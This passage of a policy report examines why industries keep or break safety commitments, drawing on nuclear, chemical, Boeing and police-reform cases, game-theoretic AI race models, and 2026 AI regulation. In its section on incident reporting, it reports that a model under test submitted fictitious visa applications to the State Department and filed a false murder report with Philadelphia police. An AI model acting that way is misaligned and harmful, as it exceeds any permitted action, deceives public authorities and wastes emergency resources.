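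The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which seemed to address the lack of checks. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in data from 1,136 plants.

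One reason may be that an outside inspector isn't independent if the company hires and pays him. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. The plants knew that the state regulator could fine or close them, so the experiment doesn't show whether honest inspection would reduce emissions without that threat.

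### When companies keep their promises

Self-regulation works better when the government also monitors companies. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They examined which plants improved after committing to police themselves under a federal programme that reduces fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

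Plants were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators were inspecting them and their competitors heavily, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the pyramid, in which a more obvious threat should always help. A manager who promises self-regulation to escape a particular penalty may do only enough to avoid it. But some of the difference may be a selection effect, since companies that volunteer without a threat may have intended to comply anyway.

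Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Self-regulation is therefore least useful for the companies that most need to change, and Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The most successful example of companies policing each other is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded it in 1979 to set standards and inspect every plant, after an accident that March melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By 2011 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

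The inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, who know where a plant is likely to hide its problems. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and keeps its report confidential, according to slides by James Ellis, its former president. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. According to slides from a 2011 presentation at CSIS, INPO's pressure can also lead to a shutdown or a change of executives, and a plant's grade affects its insurance premiums. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority.

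INPO's members knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could shut them down, although Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to private criticism by peers and the involvement of chief executives, not to federal authority or costly penalties. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, Rees regards self-regulation as a success, but he later called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

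The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how pressure from a regulator and from the industry's own organisation can work together. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the company's management, and the company's president and chairman left in 1988. A regulator can close a reactor, but it has a harder time convincing a company's board that its executives are worse than those at other companies.

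Each operator also had reason to fear an accident at someone else's plant. The Price-Anderson Act requires all operators to contribute if an accident's damage exceeds the responsible operator's insurance. Jack Devanney, who writes a strongly opinionated blog on nuclear power, calls this a suicide pact and says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. But in 1979 the contribution was limited to $5 million per reactor, so shared liability can't be the whole reason. Operators probably had more to fear from the public and the regulator. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill said that an industry's reputation and perhaps its survival depend on its "lowest-performing members" (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*).

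Shared losses give companies a reason to want inspections, but don't by themselves make any company careful. Suppose each of 20 companies can spend 30 on a precaution that spares the industry an expected loss of 100, spread equally among them. A company that acts alone pays 30 and saves itself only 5, so it does nothing. If all 20 act, each pays 30 and saves 100. They would therefore all vote for an inspector who forces everyone to take the precaution, although each would prefer to be exempt. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the same temptation to free ride. The chemical companies also shared a reputation, but they had no such inspector.

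It is hard to measure how much INPO improved safety. American reactors were running about 60% of the time a year after the accident and over 90% by the late 2000s. A plant that breaks down less is probably safer, but operators also gained experience and had commercial reasons to keep their reactors running. The NRC also changed its rules after 1979, although the Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the agency was too close to the industry and had left some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

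The system also had at least one near-disaster. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had found the hole. The NRC had let the plant postpone an inspection, and the NRC's inspector general later concluded that a major reason was to limit the cost to the company.

### Boeing, a company the government needs

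The American government depends on Boeing much more than on any single power plant. Boeing is one of two companies that make most of the world's large airliners, and it builds fighters, tankers and satellites for the US military. Two of its 737 MAX jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had misled its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about how the system worked.

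In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept its promises, which included improving its fraud-prevention programme. Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation to airlines, for which it had already set money aside. Another $500 million was for the victims' families, and the criminal fine was $243.6 million. Boeing reported on its own progress, with no independent monitor.

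The fine equalled the amount prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. Such a fine removes the gain only if the company is certain to be caught.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce its compliance programme. Boeing disputed this, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, objecting to the role of diversity in choosing the monitor and to the court's limited part in the process.

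The government then settled for less. In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested $1.1 billion, including the second fine, more money for the families and $455 million for its own safety and compliance work. Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November. He wrote that he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest but had no authority to refuse it.

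A conviction could have restricted Boeing's access to government contracts, although agencies can make exceptions. Prosecutors have worried about such consequences since 2002, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. In 2025 prosecutors also said they might lose a trial against Boeing, so dependence on the company may not fully explain their decision.

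A penalty is a weak threat if using it would hurt the state too much. Suppose that banning Boeing from government work would do 100 units of harm to the company and 60 to the government, while limiting its production would do 15 to Boeing and 3 to the government. If punishing a breach is worth 10 units to the government because it encourages compliance later, the government will limit production but won't impose the ban. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid therefore lacks its top penalty, and Boeing has to fear only 15 units of harm, whatever the law allows.

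The FAA did have a penalty of this middle size. After the panel blew out, it capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month, and it raised the cap to 42 only in October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's manufacturing. It could do this because the cap restricted one product without closing the company. The fine it proposed in September 2025 for hundreds of quality violations was much weaker, at about $3.1 million, or roughly what Boeing took in every 25 minutes in 2024.

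The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the company already had a much stronger financial reason to avoid them than any fine could provide. That wasn't enough, probably because the people making decisions didn't expect a crash. A larger fine after a disaster would have the same weakness. A company that underestimates a danger needs someone to check its work before a disaster, but the FAA had delegated much of this checking to Boeing's own employees.

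### When court supervision ends

A city can't do without its police, so the federal government can't credibly threaten to close a police department either. Under a law passed in 1994, the Justice Department can instead sue a department that repeatedly violates people's rights. Many of these cases end in a consent decree, a list of reforms that a federal judge enforces, usually with the help of an independent monitor. The judge can keep the decree in force for years and penalise a city that ignores it.

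Supervision seems to help while it lasts. In *Going Local* (2020), the criminologist Li Sian Goh compared cities over time and found that decrees with a court-appointed monitor were associated with about 29% fewer killings by police. Federal investigations without such monitoring showed no clear effect.

The results after supervision are less consistent. Pittsburgh accepted the first decree under the law in 1997, and the court lifted most of it in 2002. The Vera Institute of Justice reported in 2005 that the city had kept most of the reforms. But the chief who had introduced them was still in office, and later accounts describe backsliding after a new mayor replaced him in 2006. In a wider review, *Forced reforms, mixed results* (2015), The Washington Post and the television programme Frontline found enough data on ten departments to compare their use of force. Use of force rose during and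 after the agreements in five departments and stayed the same or fell in the other five.

Cleveland is a clearer case of failure. In 2004 the city and the Justice Department agreed on reforms to police use of force, without a court order or an independent monitor. The agreement ended the following year. After a second investigation, the department reported in 2014 that the city had either never fully carried out many of the reforms or hadn't maintained them. Cleveland then had to accept a consent decree.

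These comparisons are hard to interpret. Judges usually lift a decree only after a department has improved, so departments that leave supervision should be the most likely to keep their reforms. But they also started with some of the worst problems. Recorded uses of force can rise just because officers have started to report them honestly. The Pittsburgh case suggests that the first few years after the court leaves are too early to judge a reform, because the reform may depend on a leader who hasn't left yet.

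The enforcer can also withdraw before the work is done. In May 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop the decrees it had negotiated with Minneapolis and Louisville. Minneapolis still had some outside supervision because it had a separate, court-enforced agreement with the state of Minnesota. A second enforcer with its own legal powers is useful protection against a change of government.

### Four conditions for lasting compliance

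| Case | Independent inspection | Penalty beside the gain | Licence the state would withdraw | Losses from others' failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Peers and a federal regulator | Large, including shutdown | Yes, for one plant at a time | High | Probably much safer, with some serious lapses |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required | Almost none | No | Some, through reputation | No clear gain on pollution; fewer accidents |
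| Boeing | Partly delegated to Boeing | Criminal fine equal to the gain | Only for particular aircraft or production | Low | Prosecutors found a breach |
| Police under decrees | Court-appointed monitor | Moderate | No | Low | Gains under supervision, mixed afterwards |

Compliance was best where inspection was independent, penalties were large compared with the gain from cheating, the state could withdraw a licence, and one company's failure hurt the others. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a summary of King's research, also lists outside coercion and impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes. Four cases can't show that every condition is necessary, especially since nuclear power had other advantages. Only 26 companies owned the reactors in 2011, and for many years most operators had local monopolies, so they didn't compete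 for customers.

The conditions also depend on each other. A large penalty does little without inspection, and inspection does little if nobody acts on the findings, as happened when Germany rearmed. The threat of revoking a licence is useful only if the country can manage without whatever the licence covers, so a regulator is better off licensing individual plants or products than whole companies. A power grid can cope without one reactor for a year, but the United States would struggle to replace Boeing.

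Frontier developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete much more directly. A serious accident at one developer might bring strict rules for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear operators, but it might also send that developer's customers to its rivals. In 2019, with the 737 MAX grounded, Airbus delivered 863 aircraft and Boeing only 380. If developers expect to gain from a competitor's disaster, they have little reason to inspect each other honestly. A government could change this by making them share liability for accidents, as nuclear operators do. If the contributions were large enough, each developer would want to know how its rivals test their models.

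## What do models of an AI race say about an enforcer?

There is little evidence yet on how frontier developers respond to an enforcer, so researchers have built mathematical models of the race between developers. These models can show how large a penalty has to be, how likely detection has to be, and which assumptions these results depend on, but they can't predict what a particular company will do.

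### Two developers and a fine

Suppose two developers each choose whether to follow a safety rule or cut corners. If both comply, each earns 3. If only one cuts corners, it reaches the market first and earns 4, while the other earns 0. If both cut corners, each earns 1. Each developer earns 1 more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both complied.

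Now suppose a regulator detects a violation with probability q and imposes a fine F. Complying is better when the expected fine, qF, exceeds 1. A fine of 4 is enough only if the chance of detection is above 25%.

The prize for winning alone can matter more than the chance of detection or the size of the fine. If the payoff for cutting corners alone were 40 instead of 4, a developer would gain 37 by breaking the rule, so the chance of detection times the fine (qF) would have to exceed 37. A fine of 50 would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 74%. If the law capped the fine at 20, even certain detection would not be enough. The EU's AI Act also caps fines, mainly at a share of turnover.

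An expected fine between 1 and 37 deters a developer whose rival is already cutting corners, because joining in gains only 1, but it doesn't deter a developer whose rival complies. One company will then probably cut corners while the other complies and earns nothing, and the fine protects the violator's lead by deterring its rival from doing the same.

A regulator can do better by taking away the prize. Suppose it can fine a violator 20 and also keep its model off the market. A developer that cuts corners when no one else does now earns 40 only if the regulator misses it, and complying is better once the chance of detection passes 62%. But the regulator has to inspect the model and act before it goes on sale.

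Real developers don't know what the prize is worth, so their behavior depends on what they believe it is worth. If a company is convinced that the first to build a very powerful system will dominate the market, it will behave as if the prize were 40, even if the true figure is 4.

### When the rivals meet again

Two developers that compete repeatedly may not need an enforcer. Suppose each complies until the other cuts corners, and then cuts corners in every later round. If a developer gives each round d times the weight of the round before, complying is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − d) in total. Cutting corners is worth 4 now and 1 in each later round, or 4 + d/(1 − d) in total. Complying is at least as good when d is one third or more. When d is one half, for example, complying is worth 6 and cutting corners is worth 5.

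A large prize weakens this protection, since with a prize of 40 the weight has to be about 95%. If the race has a final winner, the protection can disappear altogether. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both developers cut corners in it. Knowing this, they have nothing to lose by cutting corners in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

Uncertainty about when the race will end supports cooperation only if the end seems far enough away. A developer that thinks there is a 70% chance that the next model will decide the race can give later rounds a weight of at most 30%, so it cuts corners now. Competition between AI companies has so far continued from one model to the next, which is closer to a repeated game. But a developer can retaliate only if it notices that its rival has skipped a safety test, and it often can't.

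### A race with a prize at the end

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two developers earn revenue each round and compete for a final prize. In each round, they share a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed. The first to complete a fixed number of steps wins 10,000, or they split it if they finish together. A safe developer pays 1 per round and completes one step. In the main example, an unsafe developer pays nothing and completes 1.5 steps, but it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The risk grows with the share of rounds in which it was unsafe. If a regulator catches it being unsafe in a round, it also loses that round's benefit.

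In the model, 100 developers race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. One strategy is to always be safe, another is to always be unsafe, and a third is to start out safe and then copy the rival's previous move.

In a short race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, so the benefit of 4 hardly matters. Two safe developers each get an average of 50 per round. Two unsafe ones finish 1.5 times as fast, so each would get 75 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. An unsafe developer racing a safe one would get 150 multiplied by the same chance. The table leaves out the small benefits from each round.

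| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Better for the pair | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 and 0 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 and 0 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 each | 22.5 each | 45 and 0 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 and 0 | Safe | Safe |

If s is the speed of an unsafe developer, safety is better for the pair when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33% here. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these limits the dilemma zone, and they think it is the only part of the short race where regulation is needed. Above it developers choose safety anyway, and below it regulation only slows useful work. The zone grows with more than two developers, because it is more likely that at least one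 is unsafe and wins.

At a risk of 70%, a safe developer facing a safe rival has no reason to switch to unsafe behaviour, since its payoff would fall from 50 to 45. Unsafe behaviour still spreads, because a safe developer gets nothing if its rival is unsafe. Developers in this situation may need assurance that their rivals will be safe more than they need a large penalty, as the voting experiments also suggest.

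The conclusion that regulation can do harm depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. Their short-race results still hold if the developers share the damage from a disaster, but a serious AI accident could also hurt people who aren't in the race. Suppose each disaster does 100 units of harm to the public, on the table's scale. Safety is then better for society once the risk passes 14%, instead of 33%, so an enforcer has a reason to act in many races where the developers' payoffs alone wouldn't justify it.

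The model's regulator is also very weak. An unsafe developer caught in every round of a short race would lose about 160 in revenue and could still win 10,000. So the chance of detection makes almost no difference in short races, even if a developer caught once also loses the benefit from every later round. A government that can block a product could take away much more, so the result is a good warning about small fines but little evidence about licences.

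In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so revenue matters most. Detection is now effective, and safe strategies prevail when either detection or disaster is likely enough. Han and colleagues also find cases where less monitoring would make the developers better off, because caution costs them more than accidents would. This result depends on safety being very expensive. Paying 1 per round for safety takes half of a safe developer's revenue of 2, so without monitoring, two developers earn more by being unsafe whenever the risk of disaster is below 50%. If safety took only a tenth of revenue, that threshold would be 10%.

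### Slowing a rival down or helping it along

The same researchers added punishments and rewards in a second model, described in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). Safe developers could slow down a rival that had been unsafe in the previous round, or speed up one that had been safe. Either action also slowed the developer that took it. Most of the numbers were the same as in the first model, with an average race of 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000 and an unsafe speed of 1.5.

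Punishment can work even when it stops both developers. If a punisher slows itself and its rival by at least the rival's speed, neither finishes the race, so the unsafe developer loses the prize and punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. But if punishing barely slows the punisher and greatly slows its rival, punishers also prevail in low-risk races where the developers would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

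Rewards avoid that problem but work in fewer situations, because they have to add more to the recipient's speed than they take from the giver's. With a reward that adds 3 and takes away 1.5, rewarders gain the advantage over unsafe developers once the risk passes 44%, compared with 78% for safe developers that give no rewards. Rewarders stay rare because a safe developer does better by accepting rewards and giving none, but they still help safe behaviour spread. The paper therefore recommends rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

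These results assume that developers can see each other's violations after every round and slow each other down, which is closer to the nuclear industry's peer inspections than to oversight by a regulator. The paper's suggestions include reporting misconduct to the authorities and refusing to collaborate. Real developers could do both, but neither would necessarily stop a rich company from continuing alone. An outside enforcer that controlled something every developer needed would have more power over their speed, and wouldn't have to slow itself down to use that power.

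*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares two ways of punishing unsafe developers in a later version of the model. Sanctioning all of them reduced risk-taking in the dilemma zone, but also where risk-taking was beneficial. Sanctioning only those that had voluntarily committed to safety greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone without this side effect. Voluntary commitment backed by sanctions is promising where developers want a rule and distrust each other, but it is less helpful with a company that gains from refusing to commit, which is the case that calls for an imposed agreement.

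### How people play the race

All these models assume that developers copy more successful strategies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 340 people played a similar race in pairs. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices raised a participant's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

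The 2019 formula for a short race puts 60% in the dilemma zone and 90% in the zone where developers choose safety, so participants should behave very differently at the two levels. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in behaviour between them. Participants reacted more to each other than to the level. If a participant was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. Falling behind also made participants more willing to take risks.

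The researchers looked for these reactions only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the finding needs repeating. The experiment also had no regulator, and it involved setbacks rather than fines. But if developers respond in the same way, an enforcer may gain more by stopping the first visible violation quickly than by raising an already large penalty.

### A weak rule on the wrong company

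Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled two companies, a generalist that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. The companies then agree how to share the revenue, the generalist invests in safety, and finally the specialist adds to it.

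In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875 (0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs).

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49. The generalist can invest nothing, because the specialist has to supply whatever safety is missing to sell the product. The specialist pays 0.2401 to earn 0.245, which is barely worthwhile, and the generalist earns 0.245 at no cost. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

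This drop is tiny, but it can be larger. If the companies split the revenue equally, the generalist prefers to invest nothing whenever the specialist's minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore reduce safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire.

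A minimum above 0.5 can't backfire unless it drives the companies out of the market, because any product they sell has to be safer than before. But if it applies only to the specialist, the generalist can still leave most of the work to the specialist. Regulating both works best. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without any rule.

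The two companies couldn't get this result by promising it to each other. Once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75, which would leave the generalist with only 0.125. This is another commitment problem. The regulator solves it by making both promises binding, which gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

Backfiring depends on the specialist being able to supply whatever safety the generalist leaves out. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad advice about refunds, since the company using it can add its own training and filters. It is much less plausible for a dangerous capability in the underlying AI model, which a specialist may be unable to detect or remove. The economic model also assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that companies always obey the minimum.

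Minimum standards can backfire, but not in every model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing specialists and gives a fuller account of how each negotiates its fee with the generalist. In this model, minimum standards for either the generalist or the specialists increased investment in safety, although strict ones reduced profits and might drive the generalist out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result partly to the simple cost formula they used.

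In the newer model, specialists invest because accidents cost them money through lost reputation or regulatory penalties. The model covers frequent, fairly small errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so market incentives to prevent catastrophes are likely to be much weaker.

### Enforcers with their own interests

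In the two-developer game, the regulator detects violations at a fixed rate, but a real inspector chooses how often to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 and catching a violation is worth 5. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is above 20%. If a developer gains 1 by cutting corners and the fine is 4, cutting corners is worthwhile only if the chance of inspection is below 25%. The only stable outcome is that 20% of developers cut corners and the inspector checks 25% of all developers. If the fine doubles to 8, inspections fall to 12.5% and violations stay at 20%.

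Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), laboratory experiments show that inspectors do check less when punishments are larger, but offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts, so larger fines may still help. The paradox disappears if the law fixes how often inspections happen, so it applies better to an agency that sets its own priorities than to one with a mandatory schedule.

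Regulators may also stop enforcing because it is expensive. In simulations, *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) found that fewer regulators acted as their costs rose, and more acted when doing nothing hurt their reputation more. A higher market return didn't change how many chose to regulate. If the same is true of frontier AI, enforcement won't automatically grow with the prize, although the two-developer game suggests that it has to.

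In two other models, from *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) and *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), a regulator can be strict or lenient, and it gains when more people use AI, for example because taxes on AI sales fund it. The regulator then has a reason to be strict if users can tell when it is lenient and stop buying. If they can't tell, it can be lenient, save the cost of punishing anyone, and lose nothing. For frontier AI the second case seems more likely, since few customers can judge whether a safety test was adequate.

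Journalists might expose a lenient regulator or an unsafe product. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models media that can punish a developer only by damaging its reputation, and notes that a biased outlet can still provide useful information. But the users in this model choose products that might harm them personally, and bad publicity does less to protect people who are not customers.

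A biased regulator can leave a company worse off than having no regulator. Suppose the fine is 4 in the original game, and the regulator detects 50% of developer A's violations but only 10% of B's. Cutting corners would bring A an expected fine of 2, so A complies and earns 0. B's expected fine is only 0.4, so B cuts corners and earns 3.6. Without a regulator, both would cut corners and earn 1. A therefore has reason to oppose the whole system, even if it would have accepted the same rule enforced fairly.

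Few models of AI races seem to address regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry. The closest formal treatment is *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (2026), a model in which corrupt tax inspectors disappear when bribes are too small to justify the risk and take over when bribes are larger. If bribes grow larger still, paying the tax becomes cheaper than evading it, so corrupt inspectors lose their income.

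That last result probably doesn't carry over to AI companies, because capture rarely requires a bribe. An official may hope for a job in the industry or depend on companies for technical advice, and neither makes violations more expensive for the company. Frontier AI also closely fits the three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues make capture especially likely: fast-changing technology, companies that know more than regulators, and a few firms that hold most of the resources.

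An honest regulator may still know too little to tell who has complied. If it sometimes fines compliant developers, its fines deter less. If a developer gains 1 by cutting corners and the fine is 4, a 40% chance of being caught is normally enough to deter it, because the expected fine is 1.6. But if compliant developers also face a 20% chance of a mistaken fine, cutting corners adds only 0.8 to the expected fine, which is less than the gain.

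Companies can also exploit the way a regulator measures safety. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies regulators that know less than the companies and have limited test results. It finds that companies can use randomisation to game some attractive standards, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group of users. Suppose every group must get correct answers at least 75% of the time. One model is right 95% of the time for group A and 65% for group B, and another has the reverse pattern, so both fail. But a company that assigns each question to one of the two at random is right 80% of the time for both groups, so it passes without improving either model. A developer that already runs several models behind one product could do this easily, so a regulator using this kind of standard would need to test each model separately.

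## Can governments now make AI developers keep safety commitments?

By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed laws that let regulators penalise frontier developers for breaking safety rules. The federal government of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, was relying mainly on a voluntary agreement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

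The one-page text describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, both during training and after release, for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure the models don't break into other computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and must make sure any problems get fixed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text, including the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

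Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and no agency supervises it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also has no government-appointed auditor or common way of testing. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

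On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026, according to the broadcaster CNA. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still calls the accord nonbinding.

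The deadlines make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing, because anyone can ask in January who its auditor is. But they apply only to setting up the checks, not to passing them, so a company could hire an auditor on time, show it very little and still meet the deadline.

### A duty to report incidents

The task force had already tried a firmer measure in October. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic had told the government about incidents involving government systems. In one, a model Anthropic was testing submitted fictitious visa applications to the State Department. In another, it sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, none of the visa applications went through and no government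 system was breached.

The task force responded by telling all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The statement said reporting was not optional and the government would not tolerate delays, but RMF24 noted that it specified no penalties.

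Without a penalty for hiding incidents, a company may do better by not reporting them. Suppose the bad publicity from reporting an incident would do the company 10 units of harm, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of becoming public anyway. Hiding the incident then does less expected harm to the company unless discovery would do more than 50 units. A government can change this by punishing concealment heavily and being lenient with honest reports. In this case, the company that had reported its incidents received a public demand for full transparency and compensation for those affected, while any company that had hidden similar incidents received nothing worse than a general warning.

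Penalties may still come. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, including the control and accountability of models.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

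The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to make changes. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has started with the mildest of these measures by sending its first binding requests for information, and it can fine a company just for refusing to answer or giving a misleading answer. It doesn't appear to have fined any developer under these powers yet, but it has had them for only four months.

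For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, a fine of 3% is $1.5 billion. That is enough to make most safety tests worth doing, but it could still be small compared with what the company would gain by leading the industry, so the power to remove a model from the market matters more. A similar power worked on a small scale in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked its chatbot ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. These changes cost OpenAI little, so we can't tell from this case what a company would do if a regulator told it to delay its best model by six months.

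European governments could take one developer's model off the market more easily than the American government could ban Boeing, because customers can switch to a rival's model within days. But this holds only while at least one leading developer complies. If all of them broke the same rule, enforcing it would leave European companies without the best models while their American competitors kept using them. The EU might also face American tariffs, which Trump threatened in August 2025 against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American companies.

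### State laws and the FTC

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety plan, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. California has also passed laws on AI audits, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an office to oversee them, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

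A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so these fines alone are unlikely to change a major decision. The laws probably have more effect through publicity and through employees, whom California protects if they report dangers.

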